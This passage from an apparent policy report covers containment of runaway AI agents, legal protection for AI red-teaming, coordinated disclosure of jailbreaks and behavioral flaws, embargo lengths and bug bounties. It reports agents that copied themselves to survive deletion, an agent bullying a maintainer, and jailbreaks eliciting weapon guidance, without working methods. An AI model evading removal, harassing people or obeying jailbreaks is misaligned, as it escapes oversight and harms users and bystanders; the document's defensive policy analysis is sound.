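Outsiders can contain an AI system when they control, or can lawfully get control of, something it needs. A wiki's host can make the site read-only, and a company can isolate its own network. A researcher can register an unclaimed domain name that an agent or worm depends on, after checking what will happen when the name starts to work. Researchers can also build a tool for machine owners to run that blocks the worm, as Binary Defense did with Emotet.

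For model keys, cloud accounts, payments and stolen credentials, outsiders can only inform the people who control them. Doing so may still affect how quickly an incident ends. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack, and a key need was to work out who was behind it. RAND did not tell them until the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Outsiders can help find this out sooner, as the researchers who traced the German wiki's agents to OpenAI showed.

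A report is most useful if it contains details the recipient can search for. A model provider can look for the exact text an agent wrote and the time it appeared. A cloud company needs times as well as IP addresses, because it may have given the same address to a different customer an hour later. Whoever issued a stolen credential needs to know which one was stolen, and the report should go through a private channel so that nobody else can use the credential.

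With a worm, there may be thousands of people to inform, and most of them won't know they have a problem. Outsiders would do best to publish ways of recognizing an infection, as the Honeynet researchers did for Conficker. The worm built by Guan and colleagues made unusual network connections, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords across the network. Those signs were easy to spot partly because Guan and colleagues chose not to make the worm hide them.

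## Legal safe harbors for good-faith research

Outside researchers can sometimes gather what they need for a report without breaking any rules. Von Arx and Byrd found the agents on the German wiki by reading public pages. But testing an AI system's safeguards usually requires trying to get past them, which can break the developer's rules or the law even if it harms nobody.

The most serious risk is a computer-crime case, because prosecutors can bring charges and the developer can often sue under the same law. A developer could also sue over attempts to get around the technical protections on copyrighted software. The testing may breach the terms of service. The developer can also close the researcher's account.

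Account closures are the best documented of these risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Someone who studies models for a living may fear losing access more than a lawsuit, because the rest of their work depends on the same account.

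A safe harbor usually covers only one or two of these risks and binds only the party that offers it, so a researcher may need several.

### What US prosecutors will charge

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research.

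The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy sets three conditions for good-faith security research. Researchers must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and they must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn mainly to improve the safety of that kind of machine or service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner is not acting in good faith.

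Under another part of the policy, which may matter more to people who test chatbots, prosecutors will not bring a case just because someone broke the terms of a service that anyone can sign up for. A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot through an ordinary account is unlikely to face charges under this act, whether or not the work counts as security research. The risk is much higher for a researcher who gets into another user's account or continues after the operator has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter.

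The policy guides prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. It also has no effect on civil suits under the act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out.

The definition also covers only security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has campaigned for AI researchers, notes that testing a model for discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images is not necessarily "security" work. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, made the same point to Johnson (2026) in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on AI. An agent that breaks into servers is clearly a security problem, but one that bullies a software maintainer, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's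 tests, is harder to classify.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions. One already covers good-faith security research, but only if researchers lawfully acquired the device they test or have its owner's authorization. The exemption doesn't help much with a model that runs on a developer's servers.

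In 2024 researchers asked for a separate exemption for work on AI bias, safety and trustworthiness. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing it, mainly because the office thought the usual research methods didn't break section 1201 in the first place:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is using a valid password. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the user had no permission.
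- A researcher who slows down to stay within a limit on requests is complying with the limit.
- A model processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The prompt may defeat the purpose of the safeguards, but it doesn't disable them.

Section 1201 could, however, apply to hacking the login system itself. The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was about the scope of section 1201, not the merits of the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

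The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which had supported the request for an exemption, still welcomed the reasoning because a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite it. But an exemption would have given firmer protection. There was also disagreement within the government about the law, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention.

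One case from the proceeding shows the limits of an exemption. The artist Reid Southen helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what Southen and a coauthor called a visual plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen's accounts and kept the fees. Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, cite this as an example of harm to research. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and that there was no evidence Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim. Both points are fair. The bans were an obstacle, but changing copyright law would not have removed them.

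The office added that it was not approving the practice of opening new accounts after a ban. Under the Justice Department's CFAA policy, a user who has received and understood an unambiguous written ban no longer has authorization. A researcher who then opens a second account might be safe under section 1201 but still at risk under the CFAA.

The Copyright Office began its next review in 2026. Comments on whether to renew the security research exemption were due on September 28.

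### State AI laws

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states on the most advanced AI models. Disclose.io campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. By late August, four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. These laws require large developers to take measures such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. None of the ten bills creates an offense for researchers or includes a safe harbor for them.

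Disclose.io worries, in what it labels an inference, that a developer that has to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, including one from a defender. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts the thresholds in these bills at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, so no ordinary security test would come close. But developers build their filters around what a model could do, and those filters also catch small requests.

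Such filters had already hindered Hugging Face's investigation in July. Most of the new laws had not taken effect by then, so they can't have caused the problem, though they could make developers slower to fix it.

Connecticut's law is the best drafted on this point. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so a test the owner has approved isn't a cyberattack. A developer could still treat the test as misuse.

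California's law requires the state's emergency services office to run a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, could override some of the state laws, and it has no provision for security research either.

### Britain and the European Union

British researchers have less protection than American ones. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits accessing or modifying computer material without authorization and has no defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as Computer Weekly reported.

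The details of the proposed defense that emerged in May 2026 disappointed many who had campaigned for it. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which relies on people briefed on the plans, describes a defense that would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. A researcher who found a vulnerability would have to stop without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000 hold that accreditation. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans did not address whether tests run by an AI tool would count.

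The government appears to be concerned that a broader defense would give attackers legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. These groups want the law changed, and less restrictive laws don't necessarily let researchers test whatever they like. Still, their challenge is reasonable, and the Home Office said it was talking to other governments about their approaches.

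For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One told The Record that after getting into a criminal's network during an investigation, they raised concerns with a senior police officer, who told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A company can't buy insurance based on that kind of assurance. The government expects to change the law through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

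According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the final version requires these providers to seek independent external evaluation in most cases, despite earlier talk of dropping the requirement. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

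This gives some outsiders a way in, but a researcher whom no company has appointed can't rely on that requirement.

### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues looked at the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of the developers' terms prohibited the methods that safety researchers need, such as jailbreaking. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

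Some developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so the company with the most to lose from a finding could decide whether the researcher deserved protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes Cohere and OpenAI as partial exceptions. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

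Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two separate commitments, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost access to the model.

Under the *legal safe harbor*, the developer would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else took legal action against the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

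Under the *technical safe harbor*, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and it would not restrict research for being against the company's interests. It would offer an access program with independent review of proposals and a transparent way to appeal a suspension, and it would reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized. This is weaker than a ban on suspensions, because an automated system could still lock an account during an experiment and the researcher would have to appeal.

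Researchers would have duties too. They would test only the systems the policy covers, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt systems, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

Anyone could claim protection under the proposal if they could show afterwards that they had followed the rules. They would not need professional accreditation, which the British plan would require. The protection would be limited, because a developer can waive its own right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even for testing, and Longpre and colleagues say governments would have to deal with that themselves.

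### What companies have adopted since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

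The clearest progress came on January 20, 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it commits to:

1. recognize good-faith AI research as authorized activity;
2. refrain from legal action over that research;
3. give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
4. support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized research.

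These commitments apply only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Companies have to opt in, and adopting the statement doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide says such a statement should protect researchers from the start of their research, not from when they submit a report. The company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. This answers the complaint about "sole discretion". A company that has switched on the AI statement must also go through HackerOne to switch it off.

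The framework closely follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The technical half is mostly missing, since neither the announcement nor the guide includes a promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals. An exemption from the terms of service removes one reason for closing an account, but the company may have others. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the framework.

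| Protection | Criminal charges | Suit by the developer | Suit by somebody else | Loss of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | Prosecutors should decline good-faith security cases | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Copyright Office decision (2024) | Little effect | Weakens a section 1201 claim over jailbreaks | Same | No effect |
| Legal safe harbor (2024 proposal) | Helps the defense, because the developer treats the research as authorized | Developer promises not to sue | Developer makes known that the research was in good faith | No effect |
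| Technical safe harbor (2024 proposal) | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reasonable efforts not to penalize, and a right to appeal |
| HackerOne framework (2026) | Helps the defense, for the same reason | Company promises not to sue | Company supports the researcher | Some exemption from the terms, but no stated promise to keep the account open |

The leading developers have kept tighter control over outside testing. Johnson reported in January that OpenAI selects members of its testing network from applicants and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate access program. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed only actions "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability exists.

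### Hard cases for good faith

Suppose a researcher gives an agent an email account to see whether it will obey hidden instructions, and the agent sends a malicious file to a stranger. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research depends on whether the researcher designed the test to avoid harm, so an accident doesn't automatically rule out good faith. But if a fake email account would have answered the same question, the researcher would have to explain why the agent had a real one. The UK AI Security Institute's July tests would have raised the same problem if an outside researcher had run them.

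Even with a careful design, a third party can sue, and the developer can't waive that party's rights. Some companies offer limited help. GitHub, for example, promises not to identify bug bounty researchers to a third party without the researchers' written permission.

**The agent runs on a customer's machines.** A hospital might run an agent on its own servers while the model runs on the developer's. The developer's safe harbor would cover tests of the model but not of the hospital's servers, so a researcher testing the whole system would also need the hospital's permission. If the agent answers questions from the public, asking it ordinary questions carries little risk. Persuading it to open another patient's records is much closer to a case the Justice Department gives as an example of what it might prosecute, in which someone with one account on a service gets into another person's account.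 The researcher would be safer setting up a similar agent with invented records.

If a developer ignored a report, the 2024 proposal would let the researcher publish once the agreed period had passed, unless publication itself was illegal. Other policies are less clear. In the terms Johnson quotes, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but told them to avoid disclosing a vulnerability without "notice" from the company. A researcher who hears nothing back can't easily tell when that condition has been met. Publishing a warning after a reasonable wait fits the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research because it promotes users' safety, but threatening to publish unless the company pays does not.

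The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research includes the "correction" of a flaw, so a researcher who broke into a server to stop a live agent might claim to be covered. The argument is weak because the definition also requires a method designed to avoid any harm, and the researcher can't know what else depends on that server.

Company policies are stricter. The 2024 proposal would require researchers not to disrupt systems. IBM's safe harbor excludes tests that damage a system or impair access to it. Britain's planned defense would end as soon as the researcher found a vulnerability, so it would not cover attempts to fix it. These protections cover finding flaws and, for the most part, reporting them. Stopping a live agent on another person's machine requires the owner's consent or specific legal authority, as it does with a botnet.

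### Why developers prefer narrow terms

An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a developer often can't tell from a series of harmful requests whether a researcher or an attacker sent them. Longpre and colleagues respond that a safe harbor protects only people who can show afterwards that they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so an attacker would gain nothing from it.

That is convincing for lawsuits, which happen after the event anyway, but less so for decisions about accounts. If a developer leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a serious attack, a later finding of bad faith won't undo the damage. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. One of their solutions is to let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse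 of the access they grant. This would work well for academics but could leave out hobbyists. Disclose.io wants developers to publish what they mean by a "vetted" researcher, so that people without an institution can qualify.

Cost is a smaller concern. The Copyright Office worried that an exemption could let people run up large bills on servers they had no right to use, which might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. A spending limit on research accounts would address most of this concern.

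Anthropic said it wanted to coordinate the timing of publication to protect its customers and others, which is a good reason to delay it, but not indefinitely.

A developer also has reasons to want the final say on good faith, since it knows its own systems and its customers suffer if a test goes wrong. HackerOne says the two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to the security field's best practices. This is fairer to researchers, but the guide names nobody to settle a dispute over what those practices are, and a court could do so only after somebody sued.

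## Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

A safe harbor protects researchers who look for a flaw, but it doesn't specify whom they should inform or when they should go public. In software security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. They first tell those who can fix the flaw, then tell the public once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed.

### From report to publication

For ordinary software, the procedure usually runs like this:

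1. The finder writes privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainers confirm that they got the report, reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is.
3. They write and test a fix while the finder keeps quiet. This quiet period is the embargo.
4. If other companies' products have the same flaw, somebody tells those companies too, so that they can all release fixes at about the same time.
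5. The maintainers release the fix with a public notice.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often after a further delay that gives users time to install the fix.

The person who finds a flaw normally sets a deadline at the start and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes, even if there is no fix. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls this arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors.

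Some flaws affect too many companies for one finder to contact. The main American go-between is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up in 1988, weeks after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers and administrators had no central place to turn for help. CERT/CC takes reports, works out which vendors have the flaw, helps them agree on a disclosure date and publishes an advisory. Because CERT/CC holds the report, no single vendor can suppress the finding.

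### Where AI flaws don't fit

An embargo makes sense if a fix is on the way. When a flaw comes from how a developer trained a model, there may be nothing to patch. The developer can add a filter in front of a hosted model, but people who have already downloaded an open-weight model don't have to install anything. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating when no near-term fix exists.

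The same flaw may also exist in several developers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, combining simple, public techniques revealed tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An embargo on a shared flaw is harder to keep because each additional developer brings more people who could leak it.

Many AI flaws are behaviors that appear only some of the time, and people can disagree about whether they are flaws at all. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions in 1% of conversations, a developer who tries to reproduce this in 20 conversations has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99^20), and may close the report.

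Finally, the harm may already be happening when somebody notices the flaw, as it was on the German wiki.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to write rules that allow for these differences. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, give attackers real help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce will generally tell the developer about such a flaw first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

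Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of behavioral flaws, such as flattery, deception and bad responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users, there may be no attacker to hide the flaw from, and publishing it lets people choose a safer product.

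This division is sensible, but the most serious jailbreaks don't fit it well. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks among the security vulnerabilities, although its definition requires a feasible fix and some of them may not have one. For these, Transluce would probably rely on an exception that lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the system. The public could then learn that the flaw exists without learning how to exploit it.

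Another, more debatable exception is that Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbor or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but it could harm an uncooperative developer's users if attackers can exploit the flaw.

### What a report should contain

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed a standard AI flaw report. Longpre and Appel, two of the 34, say the report should include the system involved, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. In the example of the delusional user, a developer who knew the rate was 1% would know to run several hundred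 conversations to reproduce the flaw.

Few forms for reporting AI flaws ask for everything recipients need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Hardly any asked whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide which reports to handle first.

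FLARE-AI is also the name of the reporting tool the team built, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers determine which questions come next. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such images can be a crime even when they are evidence.

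The finished report is a machine-readable file. The reporter can download it and send it privately, or choose developers, databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC to receive it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports sent to CERT/CC arrive in the system it already uses for software vulnerabilities. Its staff and the university's AI security response team review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The reviewers can also give the flaw a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.

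FLARE-AI would remove much of the duplicated work in reporting flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The version they released on July 1, however, was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a new risk, because a system that handles many unfixed flaws is an attractive target. To reduce that risk, FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally.

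### When nobody replies

A better form doesn't help if the recipient ignores it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address the company gave for reporting problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

This single case, told by the person who sent the email, doesn't show how often developers ignore reports, but other evidence suggests it wasn't isolated. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts at developers to get attention for their findings. They also cite a legal argument that a developer may avoid documenting a risk because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. Even a developer that responds may not warn anyone else, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers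 share reports with competitors.

Google accepts reports of jailbreaks, but not through its vulnerability reward program. It asks users to report harmful content with the feedback button in the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier*, by two Google executives (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), says this is because the button captures details, such as the model version and the user's context, that staff need to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google also said that the reward program is meant to encourage researchers to report security and abuse problems directly to the company, with timely rewards, and is the wrong format for content problems.

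The point about details is a good one, since most reporting forms fail to collect them. But Google could ask for the same details on a form. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button, they got no acknowledgment and could not track their report. They also found nowhere to explain a method, which they would need to report a universal jailbreak because it can produce thousands of bad answers and the button flags only one.

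They also dispute that fixes must take long, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both sides may be right about different flaws. A filter can stop a known trick quickly, but changing a model's general tendency to flatter people probably requires retraining.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone.

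Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government became aware of their report. CIO Dive reported that Amazon itself had warned the government.

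Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it saw no way to obey the order except to disable the models for all customers.

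On June 26, the Commerce Department let a small group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

In addition to Amazon's report, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X of what the hacker described as a successful jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show one. Anthropic's account of the order mentions only Amazon's report.

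The Amazon technique probably was not dangerous. On June 12 Anthropic said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. Its later account makes the finding sound somewhat more serious, because in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts also thought weaker models had the same issue. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specifics, so the opposing case is hard to assess.

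Anthropic's statements also leave open whether Amazon told the company before the government found out. Under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would have heard first because it was the one that could fix the flaw. It trained a new filter in less than three weeks and says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government's order did not by itself fix the flaw, and it took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defense. A researcher may have good reason to go to a government when a flaw is dangerous and the developer won't act, but nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic had refused to act.

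When Anthropic restored access, it opened a channel on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize most developers' arrangements, call the HackerOne channel markedly more transparent than usual. It doesn't pay researchers, but anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

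That last permission matters for flaws that affect several models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary vulnerabilities in the company's systems, a researcher waiting for Anthropic's notice is not supposed to warn another developer.

The new channel accepts only cybersecurity jailbreaks. Someone who gets a model to help with a biological weapon has to apply to a closed program with much stricter terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, not from the size of the risk. The timing supports their view, because the open channel appeared for the one kind of jailbreak that had just cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales.

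### How long an embargo should last

Anthropic also reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, and has allowed 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027 onward. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

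The main reason is that someone else may find the same flaw. A 90-day embargo made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This happened in 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one.

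The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw before it ends. If there is a small, constant chance λ of this each day, the chance that somebody has found the flaw after *T* days is about 1 − e^(−λ*T*). If λ is 0.5% a day, this comes to 36% over 90 days and 14% over 30. The 0.5% rate is an illustration, because nobody has a reliable figure for λ.

| Length of embargo | 0.1% a day | 0.5% a day | 2% a day |
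|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| 30 days | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 45 days | 4% | 20% | 59% |
| 60 days | 6% | 26% | 70% |
| 90 days | 9% | 36% | 83% |

The formula treats every rediscovery alike, though the second finder may be honest, as Wiz was. It also leaves out what happens if the deadline passes before the fix is ready. Suppose a fix takes 60 days regardless of the deadline, and λ is 0.5% a day. With a 90-day deadline, the flaw stays private until the fix is ready, and somebody else knows about it for an average of about 8 days. With a 30-day deadline, that average falls to about 2 days, but the flaw is then public and unfixed for another 30. Even if λ is 2% a day, the longer deadline results in less total exposure, about 25 days compared with 37.

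A shorter embargo helps only if it gets the flaw fixed sooner, or if users can protect themselves once they know about it. Anthropic expects faster fixes because AI can help write them, and the company will send maintainers a patch or a workaround where it can. It will also agree on a different schedule for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure.

Some maintainers doubt that they can keep up. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, told a security mailing list that it was tempting to assume others could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that how easily others can find a flaw depends on how it was first found. A flaw that a small model found on a home computer is easy for others to find, while one that took tens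 of thousands of dollars of computing may not be. Dahlman also argued that AI has made it much easier to find flaws than to fix them, and that dropping embargoes would only add interruptions for the people writing the fixes.

Dahlman's distinction would also be useful for flaws in AI models. A jailbreak that combines well-known tricks probably has a high λ, so a long embargo on it mostly hides the problem from users. A developer that hosts its model can also add a filter for everyone without waiting for customers to install it. Thirty days therefore seems like plenty for most jailbreaks of hosted models. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so no embargo is long enough. The researcher should say publicly that the flaw exists and what defenders can do about it, but keep the working method private for as long as it remains dangerous.

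### When harm is already under way

Embargoes protect people from attackers who don't yet know about a flaw. If somebody is already exploiting it, that protection has partly failed, and the victims need to know. Anthropic allows seven days in this situation. Under OpenAI's plan for serious software flaws, which Zorz describes, responders reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if it leaks, or if a public patch reveals it.

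Seven days is far too long to wait before warning anyone about a live agent, since the whole recorded attack on Hugging Face took five days. The same wait may be reasonable before publishing the details of a software flaw.

A better rule would separate the warning from the technical details. The researcher should immediately warn every victim they can identify and whoever can stop the harm, and no embargo should delay this. If no human replies within a day, the researcher should contact CERT/CC and the next party that can act, such as the hosting company. The one-day limit is a judgment call and should be shorter if the damage is spreading by the hour.

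The public warning should follow as soon as there are likely to be victims whom the researcher can't identify. It should say how to recognize the problem and what to switch off or block, even if there is no fix yet. Instructions for reproducing the flaw can wait until the developer has fixed it. If the warning itself would reveal the method, the researcher has to compare the number of people it would protect with the number of new attackers it would help. It is worth calling a coordinator who has experience with such decisions.

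Going public can also alert whoever is causing the harm. The agents on the German wiki started making backup copies once they noticed that pages were disappearing, and an agent with web access might read a warning about itself. If the operator is known and responding, this risk is a reason to give them a few hours to end the run before publishing, but not to keep victims waiting while a company decides what to say.

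## Bug bounties for AI systems

Coordinated disclosure mostly depends on people who report flaws without pay. A bug bounty pays people who report flaws within a stated scope, though usually only the first to report each flaw. Payment can also keep flaws away from criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

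An open reporting channel gives anyone an authorized way to report a flaw but promises no money. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, argue for both reporting channels and bounties. A red team is a group a company brings in to attack its own systems. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI picked the security firm Cathedral to test its defenses alongside its own staff. Unlike a red team, which has agreed to do a job, bounty hunters come and go as they like and are paid only for results. A company can offer a safe harbor with any of these arrangements.

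### What developers pay for

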